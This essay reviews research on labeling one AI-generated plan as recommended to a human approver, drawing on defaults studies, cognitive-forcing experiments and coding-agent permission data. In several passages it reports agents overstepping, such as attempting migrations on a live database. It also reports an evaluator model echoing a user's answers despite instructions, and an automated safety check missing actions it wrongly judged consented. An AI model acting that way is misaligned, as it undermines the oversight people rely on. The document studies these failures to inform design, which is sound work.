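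The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further and requires active choice in a few cases. Large companies designated as "gatekeepers" must prompt users of their operating systems to choose a default browser or search engine from a list. Apple and Google have shown such screens in the EU since March 2024, and the Commission closed an investigation of Apple's screen in April 2025 after Apple changed it. The rule targets companies that favor their own products. An AI that labels its own plan as recommended over plans from competing systems would be in a similar position.

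### The cues that remain without a label

A list with no "recommended" label can still favor some options through their order, even when that order is meant to be random. Microsoft introduced a browser choice screen in Europe in 2010, after an antitrust case, and was supposed to show the leading browsers in random order. *Doing the Microsoft Shuffle* (Weir, 2010) showed that a programming error made some browsers more likely than others to appear in particular positions.

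Doctors who list options can still reveal which one they prefer. About half of the clinicians in *Decision Making about Localized Esophageal Cancer Treatment* explicitly advised chemotherapy and radiation followed by surgery. The study also found subtler signals, such as attributing the preference to the whole team or calling one treatment the "most ideal" under the guidelines. A review, *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, notes that a list can narrow a patient's choice when the doctor rules options out or argues for one of them. In *The views of women and their physicians on decision-making*, a study of treatment for incontinence, almost all the physicians wanted patients to make an informed decision, yet the more they preferred a treatment, the more they steered patients toward it.

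An AI that has ranked the plans internally could favor plan A without labeling it, by describing it in more detail and with fewer caveats. The engineer would then face an undisclosed preference, which supporters of labels consider worse than an honest label. The Medicare trial's estimates for the unlabeled ranking were too imprecise to show how much such hidden cues matter.

Designers can't rely on users to tell them whether a list is balanced. Abhyankar and colleagues found ten studies that had checked the balance of a decision aid with at least ten people, and all ten had asked users for their opinion. The share who called an aid completely balanced ranged from 16% to 96%. It was at least 70% for aids that set the options side by side, although other differences between the studies could explain that. But users can't report a cue that influenced them without their noticing. Martin and colleagues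 therefore suggest testing new components of decision aids for bias in experiments.

Some of this is easier with a plan generator than in a consultation. The designer can require the same fields in every plan, filled in at about the same length, and can show the plans side by side in a different order for each approver. A separate system that hasn't seen the ranking can write the summaries. Tone is harder to control, because "eight hours offline" and "a brief overnight window" can describe the same closure in the same field.

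## The case for marking late, selectively or by several evaluators

People who take the middle position want the engineer to learn which plan the evaluator prefers without letting that opinion replace her own comparison. They would keep the evaluation but change when she sees it, who it comes from or what it says.

### Choosing first and seeing the mark afterwards

In the simplest of these designs, the engineer reads plans A, B and C without labels and records a provisional choice. She then learns that the evaluator prefers A, and can keep her choice or change it. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to judge later information by whatever came first. If she picked B, she also learns that she and the evaluator disagree. She might never have formed her own view if she had seen the label from the start.

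Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two others under the name "cognitive forcing", a term from medicine for steps that interrupt a quick judgment and make a person think. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then swap it for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them, but it missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others saw it after giving an answer, after a 30-second wait, or only if they clicked a button.

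When the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw the wrong suggestion immediately found it 8% of the time, and those with a forcing design 27%, so forcing undid nearly half of the harm. Across all questions, though, people with a forcing design did about as well as those who saw the suggestion immediately (57% against 56%), so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer committing first over waiting or clicking.

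A year later, in *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested the commit-first design on experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI gave a confidence score for each finding and put a red triangle beside any that reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis.

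A finding scored at 59% is hardly different from one at 60%, so the 60% cutoff helps separate the triangle's effect from the score's. The result is close to the effect of a mark alone. The triangle raised the chance of reporting a finding by an estimated 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, and by 11 points among those who committed first. The difference came mostly from less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%).

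The radiologists who committed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of those on which the AI disagreed with them. The AI was right on 94% of findings, compared with 91% and 90% for the two groups of radiologists, so those who committed first probably passed up many useful corrections. An engineer who has put a preference for plan B on record could be just as reluctant to change it, whatever the evaluator's assessment of plan A.

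Neither of those experiments used an AI that could discuss its advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US physicians a customized version of GPT-4 to help them diagnose written cases. One group could use it from the start. The other group first wrote down their own answers, then received the AI's assessment and a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed. Doctors who answered first raised their average score from 75% to 82% after seeing the AI's assessment, while those who had the AI from the start scored 85%. The difference between the final scores was not significant, but doctors who had the AI from the start scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

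Doctors in the commit-first group did revise their work, and their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The summary of disagreements may have made them more willing than the radiologists to change their minds, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure. For the migration, a similar summary could show the engineer that she and the evaluator agree about the risks of plan B but disagree about how much a night of closure would cost.

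Committing first seems to add less time than one might expect. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds an image in both groups. In Everett and colleagues' study, doctors took 688 seconds a case when they committed first and 631 when they didn't. That difference was statistically significant only when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

Users may still resent the extra step. The radiologists who committed first found the AI less useful than the others did. Participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex, but their trust in the designs and their wish to use them were not significantly lower. In that experiment, the people who liked and trusted their design most did worst when the AI was wrong, so a designer who picks the layout users rate highest could pick the one that protects them least. Forcing also helped some people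 more than others. Among those who enjoy mental effort, it raised the share of fully correct answers on questions the AI got wrong from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been due to chance.

### Putting the plans before the mark

A milder version of the same idea only moves the recommendation below the three plans, so that the engineer scrolls past all of them first. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of placement in shopping. Its 278 participants read descriptions of four products, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, they then saw an AI summary of customer reviews either before or after four actual reviews. The researchers made some summaries positive and others negative.

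They estimate that the summary moved people's attitude to a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. This suggests that an early mark has a strong influence partly because people have nothing yet to weigh it against, and that reading the plans afterwards can still correct it. Participants in the experiment couldn't skip the reviews, but in practice people who see the summary first may never read them, as Wang and colleagues point out.

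Participants also rated the product after every step, so the experiment can't show whether reading the reviews first was enough to weaken the summary's influence or whether people also had to record an opinion. The experiment tested a summary of reviews, not a recommendation among plans. Designers of a plan generator would therefore have to test placement themselves. They couldn't rely on asking users what influenced them, because the summary influenced participants more than the reviews in about 28% of cases, but participants ranked it as more helpful in only 16%.

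### Showing the mark on request

The engineer could also see three unmarked plans and a button that reveals the evaluator's pick. People who don't want a recommendation can leave the button alone, and the engineer can wait to click it until she has something to compare the pick with. But she can also click it first, and if she always does, the button works like an ordinary label that takes one more click to see.

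Putting something behind a click also reduces how often people look at it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people opened the sources behind an AI's answers only 22–28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people decided whether to rely on an AI's verdicts about factual claims, and could open the evidence without leaving the page. They most often named the evidence as the most useful information, but they used it less when the AI also gave a written explanation. For a plan generator, this is a reason to keep the contents of all three plans in view and put the mark behind the button, rather than expand the recommended plan and collapse the other two.

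### Marking only when the evaluator is likely to be right

A system can also mark a plan only in decisions where its evaluator has proved accurate. This is meant to prevent marks that are little better than guesses but look as authoritative as good ones.

A simple model shows where the threshold should be. Suppose the evaluator picks the best plan with probability *a*, and engineers working alone pick it with probability *h*. A share *f* of engineers take whatever the evaluator marks, and the rest choose as they would have anyway. The probability of a good choice is then

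*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *h*

which is higher than *h* only if *a* is higher than *h*. Say that engineers alone are right 60% of the time and that eight in ten follow the mark. An evaluator that is right 70% of the time raises the overall figure to 68%. On unusual migrations, where the evaluator is right only half the time, the mark lowers it to 52%. The threshold should therefore be the approver's own accuracy on that kind of decision, and no fixed figure such as 90% will suit every case.

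An evaluator's overall record can hide such weak spots. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examined an AI that recommends fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the doctors' actual decisions. That advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many of the body's systems, and for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. A system can identify the second group by comparing the treatments the model rates as plausible, so it could use that comparison to decide whether to show a mark.

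The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians some of these hard cases, for which a panel of five specialists had already rated every possible treatment. Doctors without AI chose one of the best treatments 47.1% of the time. Always following the AI's single recommendation would have lowered that to 31.8%, but doctors who saw the recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56.3% of the time. The improvement over unaided doctors was not significant, though there was no sign of the harm that the simple model predicts.

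The doctors did well because many of them adapted the advice. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as accepting the amount of fluid but changing the drugs. The simple model leaves this out because it assumes that people either take the marked option or ignore it. An engineer could adapt plan A by adding a backup step if the interface let her edit it. If she has only three buttons, her choice is closer to the one the model describes.

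Measuring *a* is also harder for plans than for X-rays. If the engineer runs plan A, nobody learns how plan B would have gone. Counting how often approvers agree with the evaluator doesn't help, because the mark may be why they agree. Designers would need test migrations on copies of a database, or experts who judge the plans without seeing the mark.

People may also treat a mark differently once they know that the system sometimes withholds it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two.

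Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, selective advice raised the share who switched to the AI's suggestion from 38% to 53%. Among everyone else, the share fell from 73% to 68%, which could be chance. The researchers attribute the difference to confident people finding it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgment. The engineer is probably in the confident group, so she may be more willing to accept the system's marks if it marks plans rarely.

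That would help her only if the marks were reliable. The AI in this experiment withheld its advice at random, and all the advice it gave was sound. The experiment therefore measures how people react to selectivity and doesn't show that an accuracy threshold improves decisions. If an evaluator is confidently wrong about plan A, a reputation for giving advice only when it is sure would make the mistake more dangerous.

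### Separate evaluators and panels

When the system that writes the plans also marks one as recommended, the mark adds no second check. A designer can have another system set the mark and tell the engineer with a label such as "recommended by a reviewer that wrote none of these plans".

Giving the evaluator a different name does not make its judgment independent. In the commit-first version of Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors pasted the case and their own answers into the AI together. The AI was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not, and that its analysis leaned toward what the doctor had written. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, so the evidence is tentative, but the precautions take little effort. The system can withhold the generator's ranking from the evaluator, and it can fix the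 mark before the evaluator learns which plan the engineer has provisionally chosen. Otherwise the evaluator may just repeat the engineer's own opinion back to her.

A panel shows the engineer several evaluators' picks, for example two for plan A and one for plan C, so she can see how much they disagree, which a single label doesn't show. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of one, three and five AI advisers. Participants in this part of the study made 50 yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. They answered once, read each adviser's prediction and reasons, and answered again. Every adviser was right on exactly 70% of the cases.

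In two of the three tasks, people gave better final answers with three advisers than with one, though the gains were small. In the income task, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. When five advisers split four to one, people's answers improved after they read the advice, but a three-to-two split brought no significant improvement.

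Agreement among the advisers had a stronger effect than their number. In the income task, when a participant's first answer was right and most of the three advisers were wrong, participants kept their answer 21% of the time if the advisers all agreed and 60% of the time if one dissented. But a dissenter also made people less willing to accept good advice. When the participant was wrong and the majority was right, 90% switched if the panel was unanimous and 46% if it was split. Showing disagreement therefore makes people rely on a panel less, whether its majority is right or wrong.

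How much to trust a unanimous panel depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Suppose three evaluators each judge correctly 70% of the time whether plan A is safe to run. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in only 2.7% of cases, and a unanimous verdict is right about 93% of the time. If they are copies of one model and always err together, a unanimous verdict is right only 70% of the time. The engineer choosing a plan sees three matching labels in both cases. A panel should therefore use different models with different instructions, and its designers should measure how often its members fail on the same plans before they present agreement as a reason for confidence.

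Recommending several options can also confuse people. In the sepsis experiment, a second group of doctors saw two or three options to consider instead of one recommendation. They chose one of the best treatments 47.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as doctors without AI. They favored the listed options about as much when the list was poor as when it was good. One complained about "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A third group saw treatments to avoid and did significantly worse than doctors who saw a single recommendation (42.9% against 56.3%). Doctors in this group often said they would rather know what to do.

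Sivaraman and colleagues expected the less directive formats to protect doctors' judgment. They now suspect that simplicity matters more, because a single recommendation leaves people more attention for the case. This is a serious objection to panels and lists, though the study used only hard cases and options from one model. As a compromise, they suggest showing the simplest advice first and letting people open the alternatives, which is the opposite of hiding the mark behind a button.

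### Marking by criterion

The system could label plan A "least work", plan B "shop stays open" and plan C "easiest to undo", instead of recommending one plan overall. The engineer would get the evaluator's estimates without its priorities, and would have to decide for herself which advantage matters most tonight.

The doctors' trouble with several options is only partly evidence against labeling options by criterion. The AI had picked all the options for the same reason, a low predicted risk of death, so the list gave doctors no reason to prefer one over another. Labels by criterion at least show why the picks differ. Johnson and colleagues' calculator provides some indirect support, since it showed the annual cost beside every insurance plan and reduced errors without choosing a plan for anyone.

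Such labels can still mislead. "Cheapest" looks the same whether a plan saves $5 or $5,000, so each label needs its figure beside it. A plan that comes a close second on every criterion gets no label, although it may be the best compromise. Whoever picks the criteria also influences the result. If the list contains "fastest" and "least work" but nothing about lost orders, plan A may get two labels while its main drawback goes unmentioned. Letting the engineer choose the criteria before she sees the labels would remove some of that influence.

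### Disclosing that a default is meant to influence people

A designer who wants to keep a preselected plan might add a notice that explains its purpose. Experiments mostly suggest that such a notice doesn't make people resist the default. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021) reviewed 61 studies of defaults, four of which compared disclosed defaults with undisclosed ones. Most of the four found that both kinds worked about equally well.

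In one of them, Bruns and colleagues (2018) asked people to donate to a climate protection fund. People gave €1.82 on average without a default and €2.95 when €8 was preselected. Some participants also read that the preselected amount might influence their decision, and others read that it was meant to encourage higher contributions. Both groups gave about €3. Lemken agrees with an earlier observation by Loewenstein and colleagues that defaults are no less effective when people know about them.

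People who approve of a climate fund may be happy for a default to steer them towards it, but they might react differently to a coding agent that preselects the plan that earns the agent's maker the most. Lemken notes that a disclosed default is more persuasive when it doesn't appear to serve the designer's interests. Lemken also suggests that disclosure may lead fewer people to follow a default against their own preferences, even if the total number who follow it stays the same, but researchers have yet to confirm this.

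Disclosure is still worthwhile because the engineer is entitled to know that someone preselected plan A and why. On this evidence, though, a notice won't make her much more likely to compare A with B and C. A designer who wants her to compare them has to change the mark's timing or content.

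## The case that approval is habitual with or without a mark

A fourth group thinks labels are a minor detail. If the engineer approves machine proposals out of habit, taking the word "recommended" off plan A won't make her read plans B and C. Designers who rely on her approval to catch a bad migration are then relying on a check she seldom makes.

### Rules that put a person in charge

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) made a similar argument about governments, which use algorithms to estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for a person to oversee such systems. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, so an agency can comply by adding an official who signs everything. Fourteen stress that officials may override the algorithm. The other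 seven call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it.

Green first argues that people can't do the job these rules give them. They tend to defer to automated advice, even after training. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. When people do override the advice, they usually do so in the wrong cases. US judges, for instance, often overrule recommendations to release defendants, and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The task is also difficult because agencies adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

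The second claim is that oversight rules legitimize systems that people cannot oversee. The promise of a human check makes a doubtful algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and when it fails, the blame falls on whoever approved the result. After Detroit police arrested a man over a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". By his account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval.

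A company could treat the engineer the same way. It could release an unreliable plan generator on the grounds that a person approves every plan, then point to her logged click when orders go missing.

Green's evidence is mostly about single predictions, such as risk scores, and some of it is positive. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The judges often disagreed with their algorithm, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that approval is habitual. An approver can fail by not looking at a recommendation or by looking and judging badly, and the two failures need different remedies.

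### What people do when an agent asks permission

Anthropic published data on Claude Code use in August 2026 to justify making an automated check the default. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may run a command or take some other action. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so careful users could have produced the same figure, and Anthropic had to show people a bad command to find out whether they would notice it.

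The study hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew it only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The share who did so was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a separate AI model reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that the check missed.

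The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer with live orders. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline over a session, since testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts people less. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but pointed out that the automated check still misses 11% of the commands.

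Many users have chosen to skip approvals. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

People did much better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Those who approved actions one at a time let through 96 of 238 such actions (40%). The two studies used different actions, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Yan's participants also had few requests and supervision was their main task, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done. The engineer is closer to the testers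 if the plans interrupt her, and closer to Yan's participants if she has set aside time to review them.

Developers' accounts of their own habits are also mixed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 of them answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Even so, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

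Being careful doesn't seem to prevent people from approving actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, of whom 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). That difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though heavier use might explain part of it.

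Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what an agent changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files. This is only a correlation, but people may examine more when they have something concrete to examine, and permission prompts often give them little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. Someone who approves it without much thought may be lazy, or may have correctly seen that the prompt contains nothing that would help them decide.

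### What a 39% rejection rate shows

A migration plan gives the engineer more to examine than a command does, and Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This is strong evidence that people don't approve whatever a machine puts in front of them. Plans come up less often than commands, and they describe the task in terms users can compare with their request. The people who ask an agent to plan first may also be the more careful ones.

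A user can reject a plan and still want most of it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes an approval dialog in which the negative option is "No, keep planning", and the user can then tell Claude what to change. Many of the 39% may have wanted only one step done differently. Users can also open the plan in a text editor, correct it and then approve it, so some objections may be counted as approvals.

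A rejection rate also doesn't show whether people reject the right plans. Suppose 30 out of 100 plans have a serious flaw. One reviewer rejects all 30, plus nine sound plans. Another rejects 39 plans at random, on average about 12 flawed and 27 sound. Both have a rejection rate of 39%, but the second approves about 18 flawed plans. Similarly, the 3% figure doesn't show that people approve carelessly, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if only 3% were dangerous. Anthropic's tester study addresses this problem for commands, but Anthropic reported no matching test for plans.

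Green makes the same objection to regulators who treat frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of real oversight. Overrides look like quality control whether or not they improve decisions.

Some evidence on plans suggests the worry is justified. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. People's involvement helped fix imperfect plans and mistakes in execution, but it didn't make their trust match how well the agent had done, perhaps because plausible plans misled them. In some tasks, their involvement made the plan worse.

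A better measure counts both incorrect plans that people accept and correct plans that they reject. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a small study, 30 participants could earn bonuses for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones.

None of these figures compares marked plans with unmarked ones, so they can't show that the mark makes no difference. The fourth group's premise that approval is habitual suggests that it does. A habitual approver says yes when Claude Code presents a single plan, but when the screen shows three, she has to pick one, and she can simply follow the label. The more habitual her approval is, the more the outcome depends on whoever set the label. The group may be right that removing the label wouldn't make her compare the plans, but she would probably take the first one instead, and if the plans were in random order, her choice wouldn't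 reflect anyone's evaluation of them.

### Handing the choice to an AI evaluator

If people seldom examine what they approve, an AI evaluator could choose the plan for them. The 89% result makes this look attractive, and Anthropic designed its check with some care. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something.

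The check did somewhat worse on a small set of real incidents, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The engineer's migration is such a change, and Anthropic's internal log of agent mistakes includes attempts to run migrations on a live database.

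Choosing among plans also differs from blocking dangerous commands. Plans A, B and C may all be safe, and the best one may depend on priorities that the engineer knows but the evaluator has no information about.

A mark may also sway AI evaluators more easily than it sways people. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports on *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., June 2026). An earlier version of that paper, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), describes the experiment in detail.

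The researchers adapted a game that others had designed for people. The player chooses among baskets that contain different numbers of several prizes, and each kind of prize is worth a stated number of points. A basket's value is the total points of its prizes. The prize counts start out hidden, and the player loses two points for each one revealed, so a good player reveals only enough to choose well. In half the games, the player first sees one basket offered as the default and can accept or decline it.

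People ended up with the same basket 51% of the time when nothing marked it and 88% when it was the default. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took the default almost every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it 89% to 91% of the time, which was not significantly different from people.

Following the default was usually a good idea in this game. The default was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their point values, and when the game offered it, average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points for people and from 163 to 180 for GPT-4o. The result therefore shows that models readily follow a mark, but not that following it hurt them.

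The suggestions are better evidence of harm, because the game picked the suggested basket at random and revealed only its largest number. People took early suggestions 37% of the time, while the models took them between 62% and 99% of the time. GPT-4o and people both earned about 171 points without a suggestion, but with an early one GPT-4o earned less than 160, while people still earned about 172.

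The 2026 version covers 14 models, including some from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families. Cherep and colleagues found that recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could come closer to human levels of sensitivity, but not consistently. Dolan reports an estimate that running them would cost 30 to 100 times as much as running a standard model. That cost matters much less for a one-time migration than for an agent that makes thousands of small choices. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, and a game with hidden numbers is very different from reading three migration plans, so a current evaluator may not have the same weakness to the same degree.

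The risk is still worth designing against. Hiding the generator's label from the evaluator is easier than getting a person to ignore one, but praise in the text of the plans is harder to remove. If the generator calls plan A the safest option in the plan's text, the evaluator will read that claim along with the steps, so the generator should have to supply figures that the evaluator can check for itself.

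## How far defaults move choices

The four positions on marking depend on different assumptions about how strongly a mark affects people. If preselecting plan A moves five engineers in a hundred toward it, the rest are still choosing for themselves, but if nearly everyone takes the preselected plan, whoever sets the default has in effect made the decision. Researchers have studied defaults since the 1980s, mostly in choices simpler than picking one of three migration plans.

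A designer deciding whether to preselect plan A needs to know how much more often people choose it when it is preselected than when no plan is. Most published figures instead come from comparing two groups with opposite defaults. That usually gives a larger number, because preselecting an option raises its share in one group and preselecting its rival lowers its share in the other.

### The status quo experiments

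Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one, a highway safety commission had to divide its research budget between safer cars and safer highways, and the students picked one of four ways to split it. Some saw all four splits as new options, while others read that the commission already used one of them and could keep it or change it. Each student saw only one version.

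| Share for cars and highways | Chosen when it was the current split | Chosen when there was no current split | Chosen when another split was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| 60–40 | 37% | 21% | 6% |
| 50–50 | 32% | 21% | 24% |
| 30–70 | 54% | 39% | 28% |

The 70–30 split was the least popular option when there was no current split, chosen by five of 28 students (18%), but just over half of the students chose it when it was the existing policy. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because so few students saw the version with no current split.

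To get a steadier estimate, Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled their questions and fitted two equations. The neutral share is the proportion of people who choose an option when there is no status quo:

share as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share when another option is the status quo = 0.83 × neutral share

These results would arise if 17% of people kept the status quo whatever it was and the other 83% chose as if nothing had been marked. Real people may not divide this way, since many could each be influenced a little. If the three migration plans were equally popular, the equations imply that making plan A the status quo would raise its share from 33% to 45%. Less popular plans would gain more. A plan that 10% of engineers would otherwise pick would rise to 25%, while one that 80% would otherwise pick would rise only to 83%.

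The equations did not differ detectably between questions with two, three and four options. But each option tends to have a smaller neutral share when there are more options, so the same advantage is larger relative to that share. After the experiment, most students readily accepted that the group had shown the bias but were slightly skeptical that it had affected them personally.

In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with 627 Americans recruited online. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, and participants had to pass a comprehension check before seeing the options. The bias reappeared in the questions about the safety budget, an investment and a choice between university jobs. In the first of two rounds, the odds of choosing any given budget split were at least 2.5 times as high when it was the current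 policy as when another split was.

People showed little or no bias when asked about the color of a new car. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people could see that changing the color would cost nothing and certainly get them the color they wanted, while a new job might bring drawbacks and surprises that the question didn't mention. Choosing a migration plan is more like choosing a job, because the engineer can't be sure how any plan will turn out.

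In these experiments, though, the favored option was already in use. Students could reasonably assume that somebody had chosen the 70–30 split for a reason. In the migration, the status quo is the old database, and a bias toward it would lead the engineer to put off all three plans. A preselected plan A resembles an existing policy only in that she gets it if she changes nothing.

### Retirement savings and organ donation

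Defaults became popular with governments largely because of two findings from outside the laboratory. The first comes from *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001), which studied a US company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically but let them opt out. According to the summary in *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021), 86% of new employees participated when enrollment was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up.

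Automatic enrollment also sets how much employees save and which fund the money goes into. *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) examined the records of three large firms that had introduced it. About 80% of participants at first accepted both the default contribution rate and the default fund, and half still had both after three years. Employees could choose among many rates and funds, so their decision was closer to the engineer's than a yes-or-no choice is. The defaults also held down savings, because the rates were low and the funds cautious, and this roughly canceled out the average gain from higher participation.

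Later research found a smaller long-term benefit. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and other colleagues analyzed nine retirement plans and took account of what employees did after enrolling. Many left their employer, often before they had a full right to its contributions, and many withdrew their savings when they left. Many also opted out of scheduled contribution increases. Over the long run, automatic enrollment raised saving by an estimated 0.6% of income, and default increases added an estimated 0.3%.

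The employees' later decisions reduced the effect of the default, but a migration gives the engineer fewer chances to reconsider. If she accepts plan A without much thought, the whole database moves in one night. Under plan C she can reverse each step, so a poor default could do only limited damage.

The other famous finding concerns organ donation. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, compared consent rates in European countries. In countries where people had to register as donors, between 4% and 28% had consented. In countries that presumed consent unless people objected, the rate was 86% in Sweden and at least 98% in the others.

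In countries that presume consent, these percentages count everyone who has not objected, including people who have never thought about it. They show how few people opt out, but are weak evidence of how many would agree if asked. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, complains that even eminent researchers have misread them, and quotes Dan Ariely describing them as the share of people "willing to donate their organs".

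The effect on actual donations was much smaller. After adjusting for differences between countries, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), describes presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health services that recover organs.

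Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment that included a group with no default. People imagined moving to a new state and said whether they would be donors. White and colleagues report that 82% agreed when being a donor was the default, 79% when they had to choose without a default, and 42% when not being a donor was the default. The default in favor of donation raised agreement by only 3 points compared with no default. Almost all of the 40-point difference between the two defaults came from the non-donor default, which went against what most people wanted.

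### The average effect and how much it varies

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis, combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out version, in which the option took effect unless people declined it, with an opt-in version, in which people had to ask for it. The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83.

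The statistic d expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. If donations to a charity follow a bell curve and d is 0.68, the typical person in the opt-out group gives more than about 75% of people in the opt-in group do. For yes-or-no choices, an increase from 33% to 67% saying yes would also give a d of about 0.68. In the 38 sets of results with such choices, the average increase was 27 percentage points.

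The effect is large but far from enough to determine every choice, and it varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative, meaning fewer people took the option when it was the default. Defaults can backfire in serious decisions. White and colleagues cite a study by Reiter and colleagues (2012) in which 75% of parents agreed to the HPV vaccine for their sons when they had to opt in, and 52% when they had to opt out.

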